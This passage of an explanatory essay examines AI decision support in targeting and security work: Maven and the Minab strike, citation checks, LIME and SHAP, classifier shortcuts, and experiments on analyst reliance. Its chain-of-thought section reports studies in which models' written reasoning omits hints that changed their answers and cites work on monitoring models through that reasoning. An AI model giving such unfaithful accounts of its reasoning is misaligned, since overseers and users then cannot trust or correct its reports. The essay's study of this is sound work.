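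### What people thought Maven had checked

Military staff put the site into the Maven Smart System with its old classification, and it came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Maven did in several minutes much of the target-list work that had once taken hours. They also said that some staff at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, relied too heavily on Maven's AI. Some expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why.

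Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of what goes into Maven, but added that users often understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

Even if Palantir is right about its contract, the officials could still be right about the effect. If staff believed that the software had checked for stale intelligence, they had less reason to check for it themselves, and then nobody did. The "not checked" row is meant to prevent this. A sentence on the target's page saying that Maven had not checked the age of the classification would have corrected the belief, whoever was to blame for it.

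Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some anomalies. Such a check was therefore technically possible, at least a few months after the strike. It would not necessarily have saved the school, because the 2019 remarks were in a separate tool, though a comparison with public maps might have revealed the problem.

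The target also went through human review, which normally involves intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. This looks like the same problem as the three copied reports. If each reviewer relied on the same database entry, the later approvals added very little evidence to the first.

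A separate team might have started from different evidence. Cuts by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reduced Central Command's unit for preventing civilian harm, which maps the civilians around a target, from ten people to one, and nobody from the unit reviewed the site. Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional process in which officials re-examine the intelligence and any new images. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but that it is unclear whether the command began vetting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

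The wrong classification at Minab was older than Maven, and planners working by hand could also have copied it onto a target list, so it is too simple to call the attack an AI error. The New Indian Express notes that no published account shows that software chose to attack the school on its own. A stronger criticism of the software concerns speed. In March 2026 a Central Command spokesman said in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) that AI screens incoming data so that human analysts can concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification. By the officials' account, the order to hit more than a thousand targets in a day used up the time the software had saved.

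American leaders have not publicly accepted this account. President Trump said in July that he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what happened. According to the Los Angeles Times, United Nations investigators concluded in September that the US had not taken every practical step to confirm that its target was a military site, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

### Fifteen thousand pieces of support

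The analyst's remarks at Minab were contrary evidence that nobody retrieved. A system can also leave out contrary evidence because the user never asked for it. Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google's cloud business, became Central Command's first adviser on AI in 2023, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Hires Former Google AI Cloud Director Dr. Andrew Moore* (2023). In a November 2026 interview, he described how such an omission might happen. This account of the interview is secondhand, from Young Journalists Club, an Iranian state outlet that credits the Fars news agency. Both have an obvious interest in a former American adviser's doubts, but readers can judge the argument without relying on his authority.

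In Moore's example, someone in the military becomes suspicious of a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup truck parked nearby may have a military connection. He asks an AI system to find evidence for this idea instead of testing it. Within seconds the system returns 15,000 items that appear to support him, but the house may still be the wrong one.

This can happen without the system inventing anything. Suppose it holds 1.5 million records about the district, and 1% of the records about any ordinary district look suspicious to someone who is already suspicious. That gives 15,000 suspicious-looking items. The same request about the house next door would produce a similar set. The items are about as likely to turn up whether the house is a military site or a family home, so together they have a diagnostic ratio close to one. Young Journalists Club adds that many of them may come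 from a single original source.

People also make this mistake without computers. Lawfare blames confirmation bias, the habit of interpreting facts to fit what one already believes, for two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan in which operators took ambiguous information as evidence of a legitimate target. But a team that searches for evidence by hand gets tired after a few dozen items. A file that small leaves some room for doubt, while one with 15,000 items looks conclusive and nobody has time to read it.

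The user could ask for the evidence that best distinguishes a military house from a civilian one, including any evidence that civilians are there. The system could also state how many records it searched and how many pointed to civilian use. A cruder test is to run the same request on several randomly chosen houses. If those also return thousands of items, the thousands returned for the suspected house don't show that it is military.

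### Whether a cited source supports the sentence

LLMs can make it harder to check the sources behind a recommendation. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, intelligence staff at a US Air Force wing say they would like to use LLMs that retrieve documents and then write from them. But they warn that a model may fabricate sources entirely and may answer the same question differently on two occasions. They ask how anyone could verify that a summary written this way traces back to its sources, as Directive 203 requires.

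Researchers have a fairly standard way to test whether the cited sources support an answer. They divide the answer into statements small enough to be true or false on their own. For each statement, they check that the cited document exists, read the relevant passage, and judge whether that passage alone fully supports the statement, partly supports it, doesn't support it or contradicts it.

Suppose an LLM tells the hospital's analyst that the account "copied 2,300 files to an outside address" and cites entry 31 in the file log. Entry 31 records 2,300 copied files, but the destination is another folder on the same server. The citation supports the number of files but not the outside address, which is the alarming part of the claim. If the analyst only glanced at entry 31, she would probably accept the whole claim because the number matches.

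The testers then calculate the share of statements that have full support and the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. They need both figures because an answer with ten statements and only one citation, which fully supports its statement, scores 100% on citations but 10% on statements. Neither figure measures whether the source influenced the model's conclusion, which requires a different kind of test.

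Two 2025 studies found that AI systems often cite sources poorly. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for OpenAI's GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers to questions about the news and found serious sourcing problems in 31%, including missing, misleading and incorrect attributions.

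Those models are now old, and current ones may do much better. The questions were also about health and the news, not server logs or intelligence reports. The figures are therefore a good reason for a security organisation to run the test with its own model and documents, but it should not use them to predict the results.

In Wu's results, slightly more than half of GPT-4o's answers were fully supported, even though 30% of its statements had no support. If each answer had five statements and the unsupported ones were spread at random, only about one answer in six would have been fully supported. Unless the answers were very short, the unsupported statements must have been concentrated in some of them. An analyst who has time to check only two citations and finds one of them bad should therefore distrust the rest of that answer.

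A more serious limit of citation checks is that a source can support a claim and still be wrong. An LLM that called the building in Minab a Revolutionary Guard facility and cited the official target database would have passed such a check.

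## Do the reasons a system gives match how it reached the recommendation?

A citation can support a claim without having influenced the system that made it. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason drove the system's output. Suppose the hospital's system flags the 2:41 login because the server is new, but the screen lists the unfamiliar address as the reason. The address really is unfamiliar, so the analyst finds nothing wrong when she checks the log, even though the stated reason is unfaithful.

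A system's stated reason can easily differ from how it reached the recommendation, because the software that writes the reason is often separate from the software that computes the score. The reason only has to be plausible, and a long log nearly always contains something that fits.

An unfaithful reason may do no harm in a single decision, since the analyst can still act on a sound justification, such as a phone call to the administrator. But she needs a faithful reason to predict where the system will fail. A system that reacts to new servers will raise false alarms each time the hospital installs one, and an analyst who thinks it reacts to addresses will not expect them.

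She also needs one to combine the score with what she knows. Suppose she learns that the address is the sister's flat. If the address produced most of the 80%, she can discount most of the alert, but if something else did, the alert is as worrying as before.

### How LIME and SHAP divide up a score

Most security classifiers compute a score from features, which are measured properties of a file or connection. Feature attribution divides the credit for that score among the features. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods. In their basic forms, they can be used by running the classifier on different cases and recording the scores, without access to its internals.

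LIME approximates how the classifier behaves on cases similar to the one being explained. It makes several hundred copies of the suspicious login, each with some features blanked out at random, and has the classifier score them. It then fits a weighted sum to those scores, giving more influence to the copies that most resemble the original, and presents the weights as the explanation. A large positive weight on "new address" means that a new address raises the score for logins much like this one. Because the sum is fitted to the classifier's behaviour around this login, it may be badly wrong about a different one.

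SHAP borrows a formula from game theory for sharing a payout fairly among players. It reveals the features to the classifier one at a time, notes how far each one moves the score, and averages the result over every possible order. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, give the formula for the credit φ of feature i:

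φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S is any group of features without i, and v(S) is the classifier's score when it has only the features in S. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Suppose the hospital's classifier uses three features: the new address, the late hour and the copying of files. Its score is 10% when it has none of this information, 40% with the address alone, 10% with the hour alone and 20% with the copying alone. The score is 50% with the address and hour, 70% with the address and copying, and 20% with the hour and copying. All three give the 80% on the analyst's screen. The table shows how many points each feature adds in each order.

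| Order | Address | Hour | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address, hour, copying | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Address, copying, hour | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Hour, address, copying | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| Hour, copying, address | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| Copying, address, hour | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Copying, hour, address | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| **Average (SHAP value)** | **45** | **5** | **20** |

The averages add up to 70 points, the full difference between 10% and 80%. The analyst can see that the address affects the classifier's output most and that the late hour adds 5 points. The late hour may have a diagnosticity of one, in which case it should add none. SHAP measures the weight the classifier gives a piece of evidence, which may differ from the weight it should give.

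A classifier needs a value for every feature, so the calculation depends on how the "unknown" address is replaced. Interventional SHAP uses addresses taken at random from other logins. Conditional SHAP uses only logins that share the features already revealed. Mohseni and colleagues show that both cause problems in malware detection. The interventional version tests the classifier on impossible files that combine the header of one program with the contents of another. The conditional version can attribute importance to features the classifier never uses, because they help predict the ones it does use.

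This can be misleading when features are duplicated. Suppose the log records the address twice, as a number and as a place name. Once conditional SHAP has revealed either copy, the other adds nothing, so they share the credit. Repeating the calculation with four features gives each copy 20 points, file copying 23 and the hour 7. File copying now looks like the main reason for the alert, although the classifier has not changed.

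Mohseni and colleagues produced this effect in a real malware detector by adding exact copies of 20 features. The detector stayed just as accurate, but the original features lost 49.5% of their credit. In a second type of detector, the average loss was about 38%, and some groups of features lost more than 80%. Security data contains many near-duplicates, so an analyst should be wary of relying heavily on the order of a SHAP list.

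### Do the methods agree?

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) ran the first broad comparison of explanation methods on security tasks. They applied six methods to four neural networks: two that detect malicious Android apps, one that detects malicious PDF files and one that finds vulnerabilities in source code. They tested faithfulness by blanking out the features that a method ranked highest. If those features drove the prediction, its score should fall quickly.

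The methods often identified different features for the same case. On the vulnerability finder, LIME counted a line of code as evidence against a flaw when another method counted it as evidence for one. LIME and SHAP both rely on random alterations, so less than half of each method's top features stayed the same over three runs on identical inputs. For one of the Android detectors, they also failed to produce a meaningful explanation for most harmless apps.

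Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that use the network's internal parameters, did best overall. They gave the same answer every time, and removing the features these methods picked out generally made the score fall fastest. A hospital that rents its detector from a vendor may not have access to those parameters, which both methods need.

A method can also give the same explanation on every run and still mislead. LIME's altered copies may describe network traffic that no computer could send, such as a connection whose smallest packet is larger than its largest. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) changed how LIME samples its copies and repaired any that described impossible traffic. In six of their twelve comparisons, ordinary LIME had ranked the same features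 highest on every run. With the realistic copies, the average overlap in top features across those six fell from 1.0 to 0.575, so the earlier consistency had depended on how LIME built its copies.

They also measured how well the credit given to features correlated with the change in score when those features were replaced with average values. In five of the twelve comparisons, the correlation changed sign depending on the choice of copies. A negative correlation means that features with more credit tended to matter less, so this choice could reverse the conclusion about whether LIME was faithful.

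Recent studies do not agree on the best method either. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification*, a 2025 comparison on 2,000 data points, found a method called DeepLIFT more faithful than SHAP. El-Mahmoud and colleagues found SHAP more faithful on average for their neural network. The two studies used different classifiers and measures, so both results may be right, and a security team can't safely choose a method from someone else's ranking.

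Even the removal test is hard to interpret. *Shortcut in Generalization* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied models that classify encrypted traffic. Setting the internet addresses to zero at test time lowered two models' F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, by 11 to 13 points. When the researchers also zeroed the addresses during training, the models regained nearly all of those points. The drop alone therefore can't show whether the original models relied on the addresses or failed because their training data contained no zeroed addresses.

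People can also manipulate explanation methods, so the presence of an explanation is not evidence that it is reliable, as *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) points out.

### Classifiers that learn the laboratory

Despite their faults, these methods have exposed classifiers that score well for bad reasons. Warnecke and colleagues found that their PDF detector gave weight to the number of US letter-sized boxes in a document, which has no obvious connection with malware. Such features are called shortcuts. They happen to separate the classes in one dataset but may be useless in others.

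*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) used a tool called Trustee to look for shortcuts in published network classifiers. Trustee records a classifier's decisions on many cases, then trains a decision tree to copy them. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, so an expert can read it and check whether the questions make sense.

One classifier distinguished virtual private network (VPN) traffic from ordinary traffic with a reported accuracy close to 100%. Trustee reproduced all its test decisions with a decision tree that used only three bytes. Because of an accident in how the traffic was recorded, the ordinary samples began with an extra header that about 90% of the VPN samples lacked, which shifted everything after it. The 49th byte therefore held a protocol number in most VPN samples and part of a machine's hardware address in the others,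 so the classifier could score almost perfectly by telling the two file formats apart.

The researchers then altered those three bytes, and the classifier did just as well as before because it had learned other shortcuts in the same headers. Its performance fell to little better than chance only when they scrambled the first 128 bytes. The tree had agreed with the classifier on every test case, but it did not fully explain how the classifier worked.

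A second case involved Heartbleed, a software flaw that lets an attacker trick a server into sending back private data from its memory. Trustee's tree identified these attacks by the unusually large replies from the server. That reason would convince an analyst, since Heartbleed does produce large replies. But in the training data, the attackers had also left their connections open for a long time. The researchers generated 1,000 new attacks with equally large replies but closed the connections promptly. The classifier, which had caught every Heartbleed attack in the original test, missed all 1,000.

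An analyst who had seen only the reason about large replies would have expected the classifier to catch the new attacks. Even if she had checked the size of the replies in every original case, she would not have found a mistake.

LIME and SHAP can also point to shortcuts, but someone still has to recognise them. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) applied both methods to 100 samples of network traffic. In all 100, the most important feature was "time to live", a counter in each packet that can reveal which operating system sent it. The researchers considered this consistent with a shortcut, but not proof of one.

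Models newer than the 2022 classifiers have the same problem. Yu and colleagues compared an easier test, in which connections started by the same computer could appear in both the training and the test data, with a harder one that kept each computer's connections in only one of the two. On the harder test, the F1 score of a model called YaTC fell from 78.3 to 23.2 on one dataset and from 99.1 to 75.2 on another. Much of the original performance evidently depended on the same computers appearing in the training data. This matters to a hospital buying such a model, because its own computers will not have been in the vendor's training data.

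### Should the model be simple enough to read?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues for replacing opaque models with interpretable ones, such as a short list of rules, whose workings people can follow directly. The model is then its own explanation, so the explanation necessarily matches how the model reached its recommendation.

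Rudin argues against separate explanations partly on logical grounds. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly could replace the model, so one that cannot replace it must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user cannot tell which ones. It may also predict the model's output from features the model does not use. Rudin's example is a model that uses age and criminal record to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both features are correlated with race in American data, so an explanation based on race could predict the output quite well even though the model does not use race.

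Rudin disputes the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, arguing that the difference is often negligible when the data consists of meaningful features. According to Rudin, three rules based on age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool used by American courts that needs more than 130 inputs. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped her team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than the choice of algorithm did.

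Jacobs and colleagues write that network security data is too rich for experts to design readable models by hand, and that replacing opaque models with interpretable ones is generally impractical. They prefer to train an opaque model and then extract a readable account of it.

The Trustee results support both sides. In the VPN case, a tree with three questions did as well as the neural network on the test data, so the network's added complexity did not improve its performance there. But the full tree for the intrusion classifier that missed the new Heartbleed attacks had 899 nodes, and a reader could follow a single path through it but not take in the whole. Trustee made the tree readable by cutting it down to its main branches, which again raises Rudin's objection that a simplified account must be wrong somewhere.

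An interpretable model trained on the same recordings would also have learned the VPN shortcut, but an expert could have noticed the rule about byte 49 and asked why it was there.

Rudin has the better case for the hospital's login alerts, which rest on a handful of meaningful features. A buyer could reasonably ask the vendor to show that its opaque model beats a short list of rules on another hospital's data. Her advice is harder to apply to drone video. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in image recognition, though she argues that designers can build some interpretability into those models too. Her advice is also harder to apply to an LLM that summarises incidents, because no three-rule model could do the same job.

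### Testing an LLM's stated reasoning

An LLM can generate step-by-step reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text may leave out something that determined the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached it.

Researchers test this by adding a cue to the input. In the hospital, they would first give the LLM the original alert and record its recommendation, say, to keep watching. They would then add one line to the ticket, "The shift supervisor thinks this is theft", and run the LLM again. If the recommendation changes to isolation, the remark very probably caused the change. If the stated reasoning then discusses the address and the files but leaves out the remark, it is unfaithful. The faithfulness rate is the share of changed answers in which the reasoning mentions the cue.

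An omission like this could do serious damage because the supervisor might take the LLM's recommendation as independent confirmation of his suspicion when it only repeats that suspicion.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced a method of planting cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and checking whether models' written reasoning mentioned them. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the reasoning did not mention them (Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*).

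In 2025, Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so an analyst should not assume that a detailed explanation is an honest one.

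Those models are now old. Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight (downloadable) models, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. There appear to be no comparable public figures for the closed models of 2026, so a buyer can't assume that a newer or larger model is more faithful.

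How often the reasoning mentioned the hint also depended on the type of hint. When the hint was a suggestion from the user, the reasoning mentioned it 53.9% of the time. This type is probably the most relevant of the six to security work, because tickets often contain colleagues' opinions.

Reasoning models write a draft, often called thinking, and then a final answer, which is shorter and has to leave something out. A security product that hides the draft will often hide the only mention of what changed the recommendation. In a keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the drafts and 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, only the draft mentioned the hint, and in 11.8% neither text did. Both studies tested 12 open-weight models and may share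 data, so the second may add little independent support.

These percentages are approximate. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The questions came from exams, so rates on security alerts will probably differ.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes what the test measures, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the supervisor's remark might lead the LLM to look harder at the file log and then base its answer on the log. Its stated reasoning would be accurate but incomplete. This is a fair defence, but the supervisor would still want to know that his remark had prompted the closer look.

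Another test removes the written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues argued in 2023 that if the answer stays the same, the model probably added the reasoning after reaching it. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions this measure because a capable model can answer an easy question with or without written reasoning. An unchanged answer may therefore reflect the model's ability rather than unfaithful reasoning.

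Young cites work by Baker and colleagues, who argue that a chain of thought can help people monitor a model even when it does not fully reflect the model's computation. The analyst learns something important if the hospital's LLM writes that it is recommending isolation because the supervisor wants it, but she learns much less if it writes nothing like that.

### Citations added after the answer

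An LLM can form its answer first and then find a document to cite for it, which researchers call post-rationalisation. The citation may pass every check of whether the source supports the sentence, because the model picked a source that does.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes a test for whether a model finds a source to match an answer it already has. The researchers gave the model documents that contained its earlier answer only by chance. If the model cited one of them, they took this as a sign that it had done so. They tested only Command R+ and concluded that the behaviour was probably common.

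Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the work with an extra control. On questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven was unfaithful. They also tested three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers. The agents produced unfaithful citations at about the same rate as the model they came from, and one did slightly worse. This makes sense, because a correct answer earned the same reward whether or not the agent had used the source it cited.

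Suppose the hospital's LLM recommends isolation and cites entry 31 in the file log, which shows 2,300 copied files. The analyst can open the entry and use it to justify her decision, even if the LLM added the citation after reaching its recommendation. But if she later discovers that entry 31 was a logging error, she can't assume the LLM would have recommended anything different without it.

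## Do explanations and evidence lead analysts to better decisions?

Seeing entry 31 may help the analyst make a better decision even if the entry did not influence the hospital's LLM. Studies that ask analysts what they want from an explanation often get different results from studies that measure what people decide when they get one.

### What analysts say they want

*Too Much to Trust* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 248 SOC workers and interviewed 24. It reports that participants would accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. One analyst said extra information that was "60%" accurate would still save time in about 60% of cases, and that users would learn from experience when to ignore it.

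Accepting a less accurate system in exchange for explanations could lead to worse decisions. Suppose the hospital can buy a system that is right 90 times in 100 and gives no reasons, or one that is right 80 times in 100 and explains itself. An analyst who accepts everything from the first makes 90 correct decisions. To match that with the second, she has to catch half of its 20 errors without rejecting any correct advice. Her willingness to accept the less accurate system is not evidence that its explanations would help her that much.

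The interviews are more useful for deciding what an explanation should contain. Analysts wanted the facts that triggered the alert, such as where an email came from, and a clear next step. They also wanted local context, such as whether this user had ever opened this file at this hour, and wanted to know how several alerts were related. They rarely mentioned using detailed feature scores like those SHAP produces. They mostly asked for a justification of the alert and cared less about how the model had reached its output.

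Rastogi and colleagues also propose a curve in which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls with too much. They drew it by coding interview remarks for trust and level of detail, so it describes attitudes. In a pilot with a prototype that adapts its explanations to the user, average triage time fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes and reported workload fell by 18%. These figures are encouraging, but they don't include how many alerts the analysts judged correctly.

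Explanations also take time to read. Singh and Mulgund (2025) interviewed 12 security professionals for *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity* and named this burden "explanation load". AI gave the interviewees fewer raw events to read, but it added confidence scores, highlighted features and evidence trails that someone had to check. Singh's research now covers 32 interviews, according to *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, a University at Buffalo news item that AI wrote and a staff member edited.

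Singh's interviewees also wanted decisions they could defend to regulators, lawyers and auditors. This is reasonable, but it can conflict with accuracy. An analyst may find it easier to defend a mistake made by following well-documented advice than one made by overriding it on a hunch, even if her hunches are usually right. She could therefore value explanations because they help her defend her decisions, even if they never change her mind.

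Records of what analysts do are better evidence than interviews. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. Analysts mostly used it to interpret technical data, such as an unfamiliar command, and to improve their writing. They made the important judgements themselves. CSIRO, the Australian science agency behind the research, concludes in its *AI cybersecurity study* that analysts preferred to get evidence and context to support their own decisions.

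The set-up may explain part of that preference. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's internal systems, and company policy prohibited analysts from giving it confidential data, so they had little reason to ask it whether to isolate a particular server. The analysts were also volunteers, and a few of them sent a large share of the queries. The study shows how they used a general assistant in 2023, but it was not designed to measure whether their decisions improved.

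### Experiments with security alerts

An experiment testing whether an explanation helps needs some people who decide without it. It should also report results separately for correct and incorrect advice, because overall accuracy can rise while people become worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

Suppose an analyst reviews 100 recommendations, 10 of which are wrong. Without explanations, she accepts 80 of the 90 sound ones and catches 6 of the 10 errors, so she makes 86 correct decisions. With explanations, she finds nearly all the recommendations convincing, so she accepts 88 sound ones and catches 1 error. She now makes 89 correct decisions but misses 9 of the 10 errors.

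Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four ways of explaining a recommendation. The participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background. They sorted simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives, with four alerts in each style:

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time | Workload (0–100) |
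|---|---|---|---|
| A bar showing the AI's confidence | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| A counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| A confidence bar, with reasons the user could open | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

A counterfactual describes a change that would have altered the recommendation. For example, an alert would have had a lower priority if the address had not been on a list of known threats. In some cases, participants could move a slider and watch the recommendation change. They found this tiring but valued it as a way to test the AI's logic. They read the written reasons quickly, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

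Each percentage is based on only 96 decisions. The two best styles differ by about four decisions, which could easily be chance, while the best and worst differ by about 17. The larger gap is probably real for these alerts, but it only shows that one style worked better than another. Every participant received explanations, so we can't tell whether any style helped or harmed decisions compared with no explanation. Rajhans also does not report how often the AI was right, or how participants did when it was wrong. An 82% score would be impressive if the AI was right 70% of the time, but poor if it was right 95% of the time.

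*ContextBuddy*, a system for investigating network alerts, selects which evidence to show and leaves the verdict to the user. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) trained it on the choices of simulated analysts, then tested it with 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Each classified four alerts with all the available evidence, four with only the evidence ContextBuddy selected, and four in a version that let them change the selection. SHAP charts showed how the evidence counted for and against each type of attack.

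The table gives the number of correct answers out of 13 for each kind of alert.

| Alert | All evidence | Selected evidence | Selection the user could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, easy to classify | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| Harmless, easy to classify | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Harmless, easily mistaken for an attack | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Attack, easily mistaken for harmless | 11 | 12 | 8 |
| **Total (of 52)** | **34 (65.4%)** | **45 (86.5%)** | **34 (65.4%)** |

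People gave 11 more correct answers with the selected evidence than with all the evidence, and took 142 seconds per alert instead of 187. With the selected evidence, they were also right more often than ContextBuddy itself, which classified 75% of the alerts correctly. They had explanations when they saw all the evidence too, so the improvement seems to come from removing distractions. If anything, they reported slightly less trust in the explanations when they were most accurate.

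However, seven of the 11 extra correct answers came from the misleading harmless alerts, and each person saw only one of those in each version. Everyone used the adjustable version last, some after more than an hour of work, so tiredness may explain part of its poor result. Participants said they treated the full and selected evidence as two versions of the AI, and did not know which to follow when the two conflicted. Experienced analysts might handle that better, but they might also be more annoyed when a tool hides a log entry they want.

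*You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments, studied 139 people with cybersecurity knowledge who worked with an AI to decide which internet domains to block. Explanations, however, did not improve their performance. They did not add to the reported workload either, but people trusted the AI less after using it with explanations. Participants' comments suggest that they had their own criteria for a suspicious domain, and that seeing the AI's criteria made the decision less clear.

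People trusted the system less, but their overall performance did not improve. If they had been trusting a poor system too much, lower trust should have helped them catch more of its errors. Someone who already knows what a malicious domain looks like may gain very little from learning that a model weighs the same signs differently.

Both the wording and the content of an explanation can affect an analyst's decision. In simulated SOC scenarios, *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* found that phrasing could push analysts towards over-reliance or lasting scepticism. More confident phrasing adds no evidence, so it should not change an analyst's decision.

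### Surveillance aircraft and unidentified planes

There are fewer military experiments. In *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation* (2014), Rovira, Cross and colleagues asked 17 people to redirect surveillance aircraft at short notice in a simulation. The participants planned routes by hand, with software that recommended a decision, or with software that also displayed contextual information. The software was right 80% of the time.

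People covered the ground better with a correct recommendation than they did by hand. Wrong recommendations hurt their performance, but the contextual display recovered some of the loss. It showed the state of the factors that affected the software's reliability. For example, such a display might show that cloud has moved over a route the software planned for clear skies. The user could then see, without following the whole calculation, that the advice might not apply.

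This is a small study of older software, and the display recovered only part of the loss. But the researchers looked separately at what happened when the advice was wrong, so it is better evidence about overreliance than Rajhans's alert experiment.

General information about a system can also change how much people rely on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task with help from either a human or an AI. They varied how thoroughly they said the helper had been tested and trained, and these descriptions of its competence affected how much people relied on it. Adjusting reliance in this way may be sensible on average, but a general description does not help an operator with a particular case.

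Reliance on AI also varied with people's knowledge of it. Those who knew least were slightly averse to its advice, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people to learn about AI, so some other difference between the groups could explain the pattern. Short training courses may still carry a risk, since an hour on what AI can do might make a sceptical officer over-reliant. The participants were members of the public, and trained personnel may behave differently.

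### Evidence from outside security

Many more people have taken part in experiments on everyday tasks. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) used an AI that was about as accurate as the people it advised. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and answered logic questions from a law school admission test. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence score did not improve results further, but it made people more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong.

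Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the AI's two most likely answers, so that people could compare the case for each. This might have exposed errors where the second answer was nearly as strong, but it did not lead to better decisions than showing the confidence score alone. The result suggests that adding an argument for a rival answer does not always improve decisions, so a list of options needs to be tested separately.

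*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when people were better than the AI, and to fall short when the AI was better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

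A hospital may be unwilling to let software isolate a server by itself, so it may care more about how people with AI advice compare with people alone. People with the advice often do better. The meta-analysis provides much weaker evidence that the explanations attached to the advice cause the improvement. It also averages over very different kinds of explanation, so the average could hide a useful kind among many useless ones.

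In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use an LLM to answer factual questions, then ran an experiment with 308 people. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the LLM's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the LLM supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

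A contradiction in an LLM's answer gives the reader a reason to doubt it. Vendors who polish the prose may treat the contradiction as a defect and edit it out, which would remove the warning without correcting the error. Sources help in a different way, by letting the reader look outside the LLM's own text, but only if she opens them and they are sound.

### Do explanations help only when they make checking easier?

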